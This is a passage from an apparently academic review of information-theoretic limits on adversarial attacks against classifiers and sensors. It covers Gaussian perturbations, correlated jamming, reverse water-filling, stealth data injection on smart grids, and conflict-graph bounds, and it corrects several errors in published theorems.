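The attacker reaches this by shrinking the data by the fraction D/(a² + s²) and using the rest of the budget to add fresh noise. Shrinking alone would remove no information, since the reader could scale the data back up, but it makes the added noise larger relative to the data. In the example, the result is −½ log₂(1 − 0.5 × 0.875) = 0.415 bits.

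A label-only attacker sees U but not the noise. In the example, his best attack is to use the whole budget to halve the signal.

| Attacker (a² = s² = 1, D = 0.25) | Best perturbation | Information left (bits) | Budget that removes all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.500 | – |
| Blind | Fresh noise of variance 0.25 | 0.424 | No finite budget |
| Data-only | −0.125X plus fresh noise of variance 0.219 | 0.415 | a² + s² = 2 |
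| Label-only | −0.5U | 0.161 | a² = 1 |
| Informed | −0.456U + 0.206W | 0.134 | a² = 1 |

Here, an attacker who sees the data but not the label does only 0.009 bits more damage than blind noise. Also knowing the label raises the total damage from 0.085 to 0.366 bits. The last column has the same explanation. An attacker who can't separate the signal from the noise has to cancel both to be sure of removing the signal, which requires a² + s² instead of a².

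We can represent each variable as a vector whose length is its standard deviation, with the cosine of the angle between two vectors equal to their correlation. The clean data then lie at 45° to the label, and the data-only and informed attacks both turn them by the same 20.7°. The informed attacker turns them directly away from the label, which increases the angle to 65.7°. The data-only attacker doesn't know which direction that is and can only turn them toward fresh noise, perpendicular to both the data and the label, so the angle increases to only 48.6°.

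The informed attacker's relative advantage grows as the budget D shrinks. For small D, the information an informed attacker removes grows with √D, while the information a blind or data-only attacker removes grows with D. At D = 0.01, where the perturbation is a tenth the size of the signal's standard deviation, the informed attacker removes 0.095 bits and the data-only attacker 0.0036, a ratio of 26. At D = 0.25 the ratio is 4.3. Adversarial perturbations are small by definition, so knowing the label helps an attacker most in the cases that concern defenders.

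With a strong signal, knowing the label helps an attacker less if he doesn't also know the noise. Let a² = 9 and s² = D = 1. The clean data contain 1.661 bits. The blind, data-only and label-only attackers leave 1.230, 1.198 and 1.085 bits respectively, and the informed attacker leaves 0.737. The informed attacker now uses 64% of the budget to amplify the noise, which the label-only attacker can't do because he doesn't know it. Amplification works better here because the signal is too large to cancel, while doubling or tripling the noise power takes comparatively little attack power.

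At the opposite extreme, as the noise level s shrinks to zero, the informed and data-only results both become ½ log₂(a²/D), the rate-distortion function of a Gaussian source. This agrees with the earlier observation that an attacker who sees a clear photograph already knows its label. The large gap in the table appears when the measurements leave considerable doubt about U.

These results depend on the budget being an average. In the example, E is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its magnitude has no upper limit and exceeds 1 in about 4.6% of cases. A per-input budget rules out Gaussian perturbations, so the closed form doesn't apply.

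### The grid search

Yi and colleagues checked the theorem numerically. They list four signal variances (0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9), ten noise variances from 0.1 to 1, and ten budgets over the same range. For each combination they laid a grid over the possible values of r and t, discarded points that broke the constraint, and kept the remaining point with the least mutual information.

The information fell steadily as the budget grew, and came close to zero only when the budget was comparable to the signal variance. For a² = 1, D reportedly had to exceed 0.9, regardless of the noise. The exact threshold from the closed form is D = 1, though at D = 0.9 no more than about 0.01 bits remain for the noise levels tested.

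They also found that deliberate perturbation does more harm than ordinary noise. With a² = 0.75 and D = 0.1, raising the noise variance from 0.1 to 1 lowered the information from about 0.6 to 0.2. Keeping the noise at 0.1 and raising the budget from 0.1 to 1 lowered it from 0.6 to zero. The closed form gives 0.634 and 0.167 bits for the first comparison, and shows that the information in the second reaches zero at D = 0.75. (Neither a² = 0.75 nor a² = 1 is in the paper's list of tested variances, so the list or the discussion contains a slip.)

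The search tests only the last step of the argument. It optimizes r and t in a formula that already assumes a Gaussian perturbation, so it couldn't have found a better non-Gaussian attack even if one existed.

### What was known from research on jamming

Engineers had studied almost the same problem for decades under the name "correlated jamming", though Yi and colleagues cite none of this work. In correlated jamming, a transmitter sends a signal, a jammer who knows the signal adds interference of limited power, and the receiver picks up both along with its own noise.

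*Communication in the Presence of Jamming* (1983) treats jamming as a zero-sum game in which the transmitter tries to maximise mutual information and the jammer tries to minimise it. A generalisation of von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that both have optimal strategies, much as in the game between attacker and classifier described earlier. In 1997, Médard solved a version in which the jammer has full or partial knowledge of the transmitted signal.

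The proof that a Gaussian attack is optimal also has a close precedent in *Mutual Information Games in Multi-user Channels with Correlated Jamming* (Shafiee and Ulukus, 2018; first presented in 2005), which considers two transmitters and one jammer. As in the proof above, Shafiee and Ulukus subtract the best linear estimate from each signal, drop the conditioning on the received data, and replace the error's distribution with a Gaussian. They then show that a linear jammer, which adds Gaussian noise to a weighted sum of the signals, can produce any covariances that another jammer of the same power could. The result still holds if the jammer only overhears a noisy mixture of the two signals.

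A jammer usually can't see the noise inside the receiver, so he corresponds to the label-only attacker in the table. Kashyap, Başar and Srikant (2004), in *Correlated Jamming on MIMO Gaussian Fading Channels*, give the solution for a single constant channel, which they describe as essentially Médard's problem. In the present notation, for D below a², the amplitude that the jammer devotes to cancelling is

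c = min[√D, (D + s²)/a],

and any power left over goes into fresh noise. When the signal is weak, the first term is smaller and he uses everything to cancel it. With a² = 9 and s² = D = 1, the second term is smaller: he spends 4/9 of the budget on cancelling and 5/9 on noise.

The optimal attack is the same if the jammer maximises the receiver's mean squared error instead of minimising mutual information. *A Complete Characterization of Minimax and Maximin Encoder-Decoder Policies for Communication Channels* (Basar and Wu, 1985) restates an earlier solution by Basar for the squared-error payoff, which has the same condition for adding fresh noise. The two payoffs agree for jointly Gaussian variables because the smallest possible squared error is a²·2^(−2I), which rises exactly when the mutual information I falls.

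So the optimality of Gaussian attacks, the method of proof and the mix of cancelling and noise were all already known. The attack problem differs in the attacker's access to the noise W. In machine learning, the data already contain this noise when the attacker gets them, so an attacker who knows the label can amplify it instead of adding his own. This lowers the remaining information from 0.161 to 0.134 bits in the main example and from 1.085 to 0.737 bits in the strong-signal example.

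### When knowing the signal stops helping

The jamming papers also describe cases where knowing the signal doesn't help the jammer. Kashyap and colleagues prove this for Rayleigh fading, where reflections randomly change a radio signal's strength and phase. They assume that the receiver knows the current state of the channel but the jammer doesn't. A signal meant to cancel the transmission is then as likely to reinforce it, and the jammer's best choice is plain noise.

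A transmitter can create the same difficulty on purpose. In one of Basar and Wu's problems, the jammer sees the message before the transmitter encodes it. The transmitter flips the sign of the signal with probability one half and sends the receiver a secret bit through a separate channel, indicating whether the sign was flipped. With the numbers of the main example, the jammer could raise the squared error to 0.80 if the sign were fixed and known, but random signs limit him to 0.556, the same as a blind attacker.

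This defence requires control over how the label affects the data. A radio engineer has that control, but someone who classifies photographs doesn't, because they can't choose how the photographed objects look.

Knowledge of something the receiver can remove is also useless to the jammer. *Writing on a Dirty Paper in the presence of Jamming* (2014) studies a channel with extra interference that the jammer knows in advance. When the transmitter and receiver know it too, the receiver can predict and subtract any part of the jamming signal that depends on it. The jammer's best strategy is to ignore the interference and send independent Gaussian noise. The paper proves that this strategy is still optimal when only the transmitter shares the jammer's knowledge and encodes its message to allow for the interference.

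### A stronger attack on coded messages

Mutual information for one signal at a time can understate what a jammer can do to a long coded message. In *On the capacity of a band-limited channel perturbed by statistically dependent interference*, Blachman (1962) let the interference depend on both the transmitted signal and the codebook, which lists every signal the transmitter might send. He found that reliable communication becomes impossible once the interference has half the signal's power. The single-signal attacker needs as much power as the signal, D = a², to remove all the information.

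The difference comes from the codebook. Two independently chosen signals of power P typically differ by a signal of power 2P. Moving one halfway to the other takes a quarter of that power, or P/2, and at the midpoint the receiver can't tell which one the transmitter sent. The jammer can therefore succeed by making the signal look equally like another valid one, without erasing it. The same midpoint attack makes two classes indistinguishable under a per-input budget. *The effect of statistically dependent interference upon channel capacity* (Blachman, 1962) followed this with upper and lower bounds on the achievable rate, which often coincide and then give the exact rate.

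Later work assumes the jammer knows less. *Quadratically Constrained Myopic Adversarial Channels* (Zhang, Vatedka and colleagues, 2022) gives the jammer the codebook but only a noisy view of the transmitted message, and finds the exact capacity for some ranges of noise and power.

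## Attacking many signals at once, and whether redundancy protects

Most data consist of many numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor network, and an attacker must decide how to divide the budget among them. Yi and colleagues solve this problem for linear mixtures of Gaussian signals. The label U is now a list of m independent Gaussian quantities with variance 1. The clean data are X = HU, where H is a fixed matrix with n rows and m columns, so each of the n data values is a weighted sum of the entries of U. There is no noise, and the budget 𝔼‖E‖² ≤ D limits the total power of the perturbation over all n values. They conclude from the solution that redundant data protect against attacks, but whether this holds depends on the kind of budget.

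### Reverse water-filling

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular directions, and another rotation. The stretch factors σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of H. Along the axes given by this decomposition, HU is therefore k independent Gaussian signals with variances σ₁², …, σₖ², where k is the rank of H. A rotation changes neither the power of a perturbation nor the information in the data, so the attacker can work on these k signals. Any power the attacker puts in other directions is wasted, because the reader can discard it.

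Suppose the attacker spends Dᵢ on direction i. By the noiseless case of the scalar solution, the reader keeps at least ½ log₂(σᵢ²/Dᵢ) bits about that signal. Since the signals are independent, the information about all of them is at least the sum of these amounts, and the attacker gains nothing by mixing directions. A little extra power in direction i removes information in proportion to 1/Dᵢ, however strong the signal is. The attacker therefore spends the same amount τ in every direction, except where the signal has less power than τ and he can erase it completely:

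Dᵢ = min(σᵢ², τ), where τ satisfies ΣDᵢ = D,

I(U;Y) = ½ Σ log₂(σᵢ²/Dᵢ).

Information theorists call this rule reverse water-filling. It also applies to compressing several Gaussian signals at once, where an engineer leaves out every signal weaker than τ and stores each of the others with an average squared error of τ.

In each direction, the attacker shrinks the signal by the fraction Dᵢ/σᵢ² and adds fresh noise of variance Dᵢ(1 − Dᵢ/σᵢ²), as the data-only attacker does in the scalar problem.

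The printed theorem contains two errors. The condition under which the attacker can't erase everything is printed as D < Σσᵢ, but it should be D < Σσᵢ², where the sum is the total power of the data. For singular values 2, 1 and 0.5, the printed threshold is 3.5 instead of 5.25. The formula for the best perturbation also lacks a minus sign. Without it, the attacker would double the weakest signals instead of erasing them.

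### The falling bar algorithm

To find τ, Yi and colleagues imagine a bar that starts above all the squared singular values and then falls. When i of them are above the bar, the attacker erases the rest and divides the remaining budget equally among those i directions:

τ = (D − sum of the squared singular values below the bar) / i.

The algorithm tries i = 1, 2, 3 and so on until τ lies below the i-th largest squared singular value but not below the next one.

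Suppose the squared singular values are 4, 1 and 0.25, and the budget is D = 1.5. If only the strongest direction were above τ, then τ would be 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25. This is too low, because the second value, 1, is also above 0.25. With two directions above τ, τ = (1.5 − 0.25)/2 = 0.625, which lies between 0.25 and 1, so the algorithm stops.

| Signal power σᵢ² | Budget spent Dᵢ | Signal shrinks by | Fresh noise (variance) | Information left (bits) |
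|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.625 | 15.6% | 0.527 | 1.339 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 62.5% | 0.234 | 0.339 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A total of 1.678 bits remains. Dividing the budget in proportion to each signal's power would have left 2.711 bits. Putting the whole budget into the strongest direction would have left infinite information, because the reader would still receive two continuous signals with perfect precision.

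### Whether redundancy protects

Yi and colleagues interpret the rows of H as redundant copies of the source and argue that adding rows makes attacks harder. To test this, they generated random matrices whose entries had variance 1/m, for m between 10 and 1,250, and calculated the least information an attacker could leave. With m = 50 and D = 2.5, this minimum rose from about 6 to about 120 as n/m went from 0.1 to 0.9, and from about 150 to 200 as n/m went from 1.1 to 1.9.

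These numbers can't come from the theorem with the stated settings. The total power of X is close to n, and an attacker who divides the budget in proportion to signal power leaves (n/2) log₂(n/D) bits when n is at most m. The optimal attack leaves no more, so the first two figures should be at most about 2.5 and 94 bits. For taller matrices the limit is (m/2) log₂(n/D), or about 111 and 131 bits instead of the reported 150 and 200. The upward trend is real, but its two causes have little to do with redundancy.

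The total information grows with n for two reasons. First, the attack becomes weaker relative to the signal. A budget of 2.5 is about 50% of the signal power when n = 5 and about 6% when n = 45. Second, when n is smaller than m, each new row gives the reader a new combination of the entries of U to learn from, so the total information would grow even if the budget stayed at 50% of the power. Redundancy in the usual sense begins only when n exceeds m. Beyond that point, the limit depends on n and D only through the ratio n/D, so extra rows add little if the budget grows in proportion.

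Identical copies make this plain. If U is a single Gaussian quantity of variance 1 and the data contain it n times, H has one squared singular value, n, and the attacker leaves

½ log₂(n/D)

bits for D up to n. With a total budget of 0.5, one copy leaves 0.5 bits and sixteen copies leave 2.5 bits. With a budget of 0.5 per copy, the result is 0.5 bits for any number of copies, because the attacker can treat them all alike.

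The realistic budget depends on the attack. A jammer with a limited transmitter has a fixed total power. The usual limit for images lets every pixel change by up to ε, so the permitted total grows with the number of pixels, and a higher resolution doesn't reduce the change allowed per pixel.

Copies with independent noise give some protection even under a budget per copy, because the reader can average out the noise. If the signal and noise variances are 1 and the budget is 0.25 per copy, then by the scalar solution an informed attacker reduces the information from 0.500 to 0.134 bits with one copy, and from 3.33 to 0.78 bits with a hundred. With more copies, the clean information grows without limit, but the attacked information never exceeds 1 bit, because the attacker pushes all the copies the same way and averaging doesn't cancel that.

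### Attacking a chosen subset

Some attackers can change a few signals as much as they like but can't touch the others, like someone who has broken into k of the m sensors in a network. Yi and colleagues study this case for independent Gaussian signals with variances σ₁², …, σₘ² and no noise, so X = U. The attacker first picks a set T of k signals and then replaces them with anything. They conclude that he should pick the k signals with the largest variances, and give the information left as

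½ log₂[(2πe)^(m−k) × product of the untouched variances].

This expression is the differential entropy of the untouched signals, not their mutual information with the label. The reader receives each untouched signal exactly, and an exact continuous number carries infinitely many bits. The last step of the proof wrongly sets the remaining uncertainty about a known signal to zero, which is correct for discrete entropy, but differential entropy falls to minus infinity. The printed expression can also be negative, and it changes with the units. A single untouched signal with variance 0.01 gives −1.275 bits, and expressing it in millivolts instead of volts would add almost 10 bits.

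Adding observation noise of variance s² to every signal repairs the result. The attacker can still erase everything in T, and the information left is

½ Σ log₂(1 + σᵢ²/s²), summed over the untouched signals.

Each term grows with σᵢ², so the advice to attack the signals with the largest variances still holds. For variances 4, 1 and 0.25 with s² = 0.25, the signals carry 2.04, 1.16 and 0.5 bits, so an attacker who can control only one sensor should choose the first. If the noise levels differ, the attacker should choose the signals with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, which may rule out a strong signal from a very noisy sensor.

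An attacker who can alter only a limited number of sensors erases the strongest signals, because removing any signal uses the same amount of that budget. An attacker with limited power erases the weakest signals instead, because removing a signal takes as much power as the signal has.

Redundancy also protects much better against this kind of attacker. Suppose ten sensors observe the same signal with independent noise, and the signal and noise each have variance 1. The clean data contain 1.73 bits about the signal. If an attacker takes over five sensors, the other five still contain 1.29 bits. This assumes the reader knows which sensors to ignore, which is possible because the attacker commits to T before the ideal reader adapts.

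### Attacks that avoid detection

An operator may notice an attack because the measurements no longer follow their usual statistics, even if the changes are small. Sun, Esnaola and colleagues (2017), in *Information-Theoretic Attacks in the Smart Grid*, therefore replaced the budget with a penalty on detectability. Sun, Esnaola and colleagues (2018), in *Stealth Attacks on the Smart Grid*, gave this penalty an adjustable weight λ:

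min over p(E) of I(U;Y) + λ KL(p(Y) ‖ p(X)), with λ ≥ 1.

Here U is the state of a power grid, X = HU + W is what its sensors report, and W is their noise. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the KL divergence between the measurements under attack and normal ones determines how quickly the operator's chance of missing the attack falls as measurements accumulate.

The attacker is blind in the sense used earlier, and needs only the variances and correlations of the grid's state and the noise level. For λ = 1, the best Gaussian perturbation has the same covariance as the signal HU. The attacker in effect adds a second, plausible grid state unrelated to the real one. This leaves less than half a bit of information in each direction, however strong the signal. In simulations on standard test grids, the operator would often detect this attack, so Sun and colleagues introduced the weight.

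For λ above 1, Sun and colleagues divide that covariance by λ. Ye, Esnaola and colleagues (2022), in *Stealth Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints*, attribute to the earlier work a solution that divides it by √λ. Neither is exact. For a direction with signal variance v and noise variance s², setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that the attack variance w satisfies

w(w + s²) = v(v + s²)/λ.

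Dividing by λ is nearly right when noise dominates, and dividing by √λ is nearly right when the signal dominates. For v = s² = 1 and λ = 4, the exact variance is 0.366, while the two printed rules give 0.25 and 0.5. The error makes little difference to the attacker, since the objective is 0.439 bits at the optimum and 0.445 and 0.446 bits, respectively, under the printed rules.

The exact solution also shows that redundancy gives only limited protection when detection is the attacker's only constraint. Extra copies make v larger, but the attacker can make w larger too, because the operator expects a strong signal to vary a lot. As copies are added, the information left in that direction approaches a limit of ½ log₂(1 + √λ), which is 0.79 bits for λ = 4.

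Ye and colleagues combine the penalty with a limit of k compromised sensors. There are usually too many possible sets of sensors to check, so they add one sensor at a time, each time picking the one that improves the objective most. In one version of the attack, the perturbations are independent across sensors. Correlating them does more damage for the same risk of detection but requires the compromised sensors to communicate. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) extends this work to decentralised attackers.

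### Feature compression as an explanation of fragility

Yi and colleagues take their redundancy result as support for their group's earlier explanation of adversarial examples. In *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) sought to explain why classifiers tolerate a lot of random noise but fail after tiny deliberate changes. Their "compression" hypothesis is that a classifier bases its decision on M numbers computed from N input values, with M much smaller than N. The M numbers are enough to classify clean data, but the classifier does not use the rest of the information in the input, including extra evidence about the label that would have exposed an attack.

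They prove a version of this for a classifier that multiplies its input by a random M × N matrix. Let c be the clean example of another class that is closest to the input x. To fool a classifier that uses the whole input, an attacker has to move x most of the way to c. To fool the compressed classifier, he has to reproduce only the part of c − x that affects the M numbers. For a random matrix, a perturbation of length about

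√(M/N) ‖c − x‖ − r

is enough, where r is the radius within which the classifier tolerates deviations from c. Random noise spreads over all N directions, and only a fraction √(M/N) of its length affects the M numbers. It therefore has to be far larger to do the same damage. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels per image and ten classes. With M = 10, the factor √(M/N) is 0.113, so the attacker needs at most about a ninth of the distance between x and c.

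*Trust but Verify* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compares how far small perturbations of equal length move the M numbers in nonlinear classifiers. The worst perturbation moves them at least √(N/M) times as far as a random one does on average, and √(N/M) is 8.9 in the MNIST example. The proof uses the fact that a random direction in N dimensions has, on average, only a fraction M/N of its squared length in any given M dimensions.

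This ratio is the same for robust and fragile classifiers, because every ten-class classifier can reduce its input to ten numbers. It explains why random noise is a poor test of robustness, but not why the harmful perturbations are so small. In the linear theorem, their small size follows from the random choice of matrix.

If the data contain 100 copies of one number, which is 0 for class A and 1 for class B, the two classes are a distance of 10 apart. A classifier that averages all the copies reduces 100 numbers to one, but an attacker still has to cover the full distance of 10 to turn a perfect A into a perfect B. If the classifier reads only the first copy, a perturbation of length 1 is enough. A randomly weighted sum also typically requires a length of about 1. M is 1 in all three cases, so the difference in robustness comes from which directions each classifier discards.

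### Checking the label against the input

The compression hypothesis suggests the defence that gives *Trust but Verify* its title. After the classifier chooses a label, a second system reconstructs what data with that label should look like and compares it with the input. If someone alters a picture of a 3 so that the classifier reads it as an 8, the picture still won't resemble any 8. The paper proves that a perfect version of this check catches every successful attack whose perturbation is shorter than the distance from x to the nearest example of the wrong class, minus r.

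The first experiment used DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser from Mozilla, and ten sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities*. A speech synthesiser read the sentences aloud, and a microphone recorded them. An attack program then altered the recordings so that DeepSpeech transcribed all ten as the same wrong sentence, apart from a few spelling errors. The altered recordings were almost identical to the originals, with correlations of at least 0.9997. To check each transcript, the researchers fed it back into the synthesiser and correlated part of the result with the recording. The correlation fell below the threshold of 0.4 for all ten altered recordings, but also for some clean ones, because DeepSpeech had got a few letters wrong.

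The test was unusually easy for the defence. The same synthetic voice produced both the recordings and the reconstructions, so differences in accent, pitch or speed didn't affect the check. With two human speakers, the sound waves would hardly correlate even if the transcripts were correct.

The second experiment used the fast gradient sign method to attack an MNIST classifier with 99.1% accuracy. One check hid 5% of the pixels in the middle of the image, predicted them from the rest with a network trained on the claimed digit, and raised an alarm if the prediction was poor. For the four digits with detailed results, it caught 76% to 96% of the attacks and accepted 79% to 99% of the clean images. The other check used a generative network for each digit and searched for the generated image closest to the input. On 90 clean and 90 attacked images per digit, it classified more than 95% of each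 correctly and made no mistakes for six of the ten digits.

The attacks in both experiments targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the check can look for a perturbation that fools both the classifier and the check, and these detection rates don't measure how hard one would be to find.

### The opposing claim that redundancy causes fragility

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018), in *One Bit Matters*, argue almost the reverse, that attackers exploit redundancy and that a classifier should contain as little of it as possible. Their simplest example is a small network that decides whether two bits are equal. They add a third, irrelevant bit and connect it to the network with two weights, each −1, 0 or 1. If both weights are zero, the network classifies all eight inputs correctly. With any of the other eight weight settings, it gets four or six inputs wrong.

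They define redundancy as the entropy of the features a classifier uses, minus the entropy of the smallest set of features that contains the same information about the label. Their theorem is that adversarial examples can exist only if this difference is positive. To prove it, they give every adversarial example the features of some normal example and argue that this lowers the entropy. But they never show that the new features still contain all the information about the label, and in general these features don't.

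The theorem also has a simple counterexample. Suppose the data is a single fair bit equal to the label, and the attacker can flip it. The classifier's only feature has no redundancy, since removing it would leave no information, yet every flipped bit is an adversarial example under the paper's definition.

The measurements in *One Bit Matters* are more informative. Adversarial images had higher entropy than clean ones by every measure the paper used. On MNIST, one estimate rose from 1.74 for clean images to between 2.49 and 4.84, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it rose only from 9.60 to between 9.62 and 9.94. Networks also needed more parameters to memorise adversarial images. These results show that attacks add irrelevant detail, but so do most kinds of noise, especially on the plain background of a handwritten digit. The results therefore don't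 show that redundancy made the classifier vulnerable.

In another test, networks trained on more adversarial examples were more robust, and their last-layer features had lower entropy. The paper recommends compressing inputs as far as accuracy allows, for example by saving images as low-quality JPEGs.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Much of the conflict comes from using "redundancy" in two senses. Yi and colleagues use it for additional evidence about the label, while *One Bit Matters* uses it for bits that are irrelevant to the label. Exact copies of a signal add no entropy, so a hundred copies are no more redundant than one in the *One Bit Matters* sense. A designer could follow both recommendations by keeping every copy of the relevant signal and discarding everything else.

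They do disagree about whether a classifier is safest with the smallest set of features that is sufficient for clean data. *One Bit Matters* implies that it is. Under the compression hypothesis, such a classifier is vulnerable because it has discarded evidence that becomes useful only during an attack. The example of the hundred copies favours the compression hypothesis. On clean data, the average of all the copies equals the first copy, so the two have the same entropy and the same information about the label. Under attack, changing the average takes a perturbation ten times as large as changing the first copy, a difference that a definition based only on clean data can't capture.

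Even so, the example doesn't show that trained networks behave like the classifier that reads one copy. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on a related question from networks with compressible weights, in which a few neurons or singular values dominate each layer. Engineers like such networks because they can remove the rest of the layer with little loss of accuracy.

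A layer's singular values measure how strongly it amplifies signals in different directions. Suppose their squares add up to 100. If the layer spreads this total evenly over 100 directions, it amplifies none of them. If it concentrates the total evenly in four directions, it amplifies each of those fivefold, so a perturbation aimed at one of them is five times as large when it reaches the next layer. Barsbey and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on how much an attack can raise the loss. An upper limit can't prove that a network is fragile, but in a test on small networks this one had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured drop in robustness.

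They then made networks more compressible in several ways, including penalties during training and layers with a limited number of singular values. Robustness fell in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but the more compressible networks were still less robust. Compressibility also made it easier to find universal perturbations, which fool a network on many different inputs. Making all the weights larger reduced robustness too, but didn't make universal perturbations easier to find.

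These results fit the idea that relying on a few directions makes a network fragile. They don't contradict the measurements in *One Bit Matters*, which concern the entropy of features rather than the concentration of weights. *One Bit Matters* also made networks more robust and then measured their features, whereas Barsbey and colleagues made networks more compressible and then measured their robustness. They didn't test the advice to compress the inputs.

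Earlier research on compressed networks has produced mixed results. Barsbey and colleagues list several papers that found sparse networks to be more robust, and others in which the effect depended on the type of attack and the kind and degree of compression. In one of the latter, moderate sparsity helped and extreme sparsity did harm. Their own remedies keep some compression. They preserved more robustness when they chose how many neurons to remove from each layer based on the error this caused, instead of removing the same share from every layer. A training penalty that made the dominant neurons in each layer more equal in strength also helped. They suggest combining moderate pruning with other methods, such as storing the weights at lower precision.

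None of this changes how much information an attacker can remove from the data. Determining whether image datasets are themselves fragile requires a calculation on the data, without any network.

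## Computing the optimal attack on discrete data and image datasets

If the data can take only finitely many values, the attack problem has finitely many unknowns. For a single bit, there are four unknowns, and the solution can be written in one line. For thousands of images, a computer can find the solution from a graph that shows which images an attacker could cause to be confused with each other.

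### One bit

In the coin example, the label U is a fair bit and the sensor's reading X is wrong 10% of the time. The attacker sees both and may flip the reading, as long as the total probability of a flip is at most ε. Yi and colleagues formulate this problem with four unknowns, the probabilities of a flip for each combination of label and reading.

Symmetry reduces the four unknowns to one. Swapping 0 and 1 turns any attack into a mirror image that uses the same budget and leaves the same information. Since the problem is convex, an even mixture of the two leaves no more information than either. The attacker can therefore treat heads and tails alike, and Y is a reading with some error rate f that contains 1 − h(f) bits, where h is the binary entropy. To bring f as close as possible to 50%, the attacker flips only correct readings, so

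min I(U;Y) = 1 − h(0.1 + ε) for ε up to 0.4.

This gives 0.531 bits at ε = 0, 0.278 at 0.1, 0.119 at 0.2 and zero at 0.4. A blind attacker raises the error rate only to 0.1 + 0.8ε and needs ε = 0.5 to remove all the information.

For any two bits, the smallest budget that lets an informed attacker remove everything is

min[P(U=0), P(U=1)] × |P(X=0|U=0) − P(X=0|U=1)|,

because it is enough to make the readings for the rarer label look like those for the more common one. For the coin sensor, this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

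### A correction to the published theorem

Yi and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 gives conditions that the optimal attack must satisfy for any two bits, but they are wrong. If all four combinations of label and reading can occur, the theorem implies that the best attack makes Y independent of U, whatever the budget. For the coin sensor at ε = 0.1, the theorem therefore gives zero remaining information instead of 0.278 bits.

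The error comes from how the constraints are handled. The standard method assigns each constraint a Lagrange multiplier. Yi and colleagues assign a multiplier λ to the budget but none to the requirement that each flip probability lie between 0 and 1. They then set every derivative to zero, which is right only for probabilities strictly between these limits. In the coin example, the probability of flipping a wrong reading is 0, the lower limit, because flipping it would help the reader.

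To state the correct conditions, let x′ be the opposite of reading x, and define

G(u,x) = log₂ [P(Y=x|U=u) / P(Y=x)] − log₂ [P(Y=x′|U=u) / P(Y=x′)].

G(u,x) is the information that the attacker removes, per unit of budget, by flipping a few more readings x when the label is u. At the optimum there is a threshold λ ≥ 0 such that the attacker never flips where G(u,x) < λ, always flips where G(u,x) > λ, and flips some of the time only where G(u,x) = λ. If any budget is left over, λ = 0.

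For the coin sensor at ε = 0.1, G is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 for correct readings and −2 for wrong ones, so λ = 2. The attacker flips one ninth of the correct readings and no wrong ones. Since λ is also the rate at which extra budget removes information, increasing ε by 0.01 would remove about 0.02 more bits.

The theorem's conclusion holds when the budget is large enough to remove all the information, and Yi and colleagues restrict it to large budgets in their comments after the proof. Their experiment contradicts the unrestricted version. They tried 100 values for each of the four probabilities (100 million combinations), and the information for the coin sensor fell as the budget grew.

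Another distribution in the experiment, with probabilities 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, sums to only 0.8. Rescaling it gives a sensor that is wrong 25% of the time, with 0.189 bits of information before the attack and none at ε = 0.25. Yi and colleagues also report that a tiny budget removes all the information when the four combinations are equally likely or when one of them is almost certain. Neither case shows much fragility, because even without an attack the reading contains no information about the label in the first case and little in the second, where the label is already very predictable. In the abstract of their 2024 version, they still claim optimal attacks for discrete signals and mention no correction.

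### Fooling one reader or every reader

Up to a budget of 0.4, an attacker who wants to fool a reader that trusts the sensor and an attacker who wants to minimise information both flip correct readings. Beyond 0.4, their best attacks differ.

| Probability of a flip (correct readings only) | Information left (bits) | Error rate of a reader that trusts the sensor | Error rate of the best reader |
|---|---|---|---|
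| 0 | 0.531 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.278 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 0.189 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, the attacker has flipped every correct reading, so the trusting reader is always wrong. But a reader that reverses the readings is always right, so they now contain a full bit of information, almost twice as much as before the attack. Similarly, a neural network could misclassify every attacked image in a dataset even if the images still determined their labels.

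### The conflict graph

An image dataset is discrete if we treat its images as the only possible clean data. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) use this to compute the optimal robust loss for two classes, which is the lowest cross-entropy loss any classifier could reach against a per-input attack. In their conflict graph, each labelled image v is a point with probability p_v, and an edge joins two points of different classes if the attacker can perturb both into the same input. Under an ℓ2 budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to ε, this happens when the two images are at most 2ε apart.

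Let q_v be the lowest probability that a classifier gives to the correct label of v anywhere the attacker can move v. The worst loss on v is then −log₂ q_v. If u and v are in conflict, the attacker can move both to the same point, where the classifier's probabilities for the two labels add up to 1, so q_u + q_v can't exceed 1.

There are no other restrictions. For any values of q that satisfy this condition on every edge, we can construct a classifier that achieves them. At each place, it gives the first class the highest q_v among the first-class points that can reach it, and gives the rest to the second class. The optimal robust loss is therefore the solution of

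minimise −Σ p_v log₂ q_v
subject to 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1 for every point and q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every edge.

The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so a solver can find the true minimum. Information theorists call this minimum graph entropy, which Körner introduced in 1973 to solve a coding problem. By the minimax theorem of Wang and colleagues, it is also the greatest H(U|Y) the attacker can cause. Subtracting it from H(U) gives the least information about U that the attacker can leave in Y.

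Consider four equally likely points on a line, with ε = 1. Class A has points at 0 and 10, and class B has points at −1.5 and 1.5. The point at 0 conflicts with both B points, while the point at 10 has no conflicts and gets q = 1. If the point at 0 gets q = s, the B points can each get 1 − s, and the loss is

−¼ [log₂ s + 2 log₂(1 − s)].

This is smallest at s = 1/3, where it is 0.689 bits (0.477 nats, the unit Bhagoji and colleagues use). The lowest possible error rate is 1/4, which a classifier achieves by misclassifying only the point at 0.

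### Reading the attack from the dual

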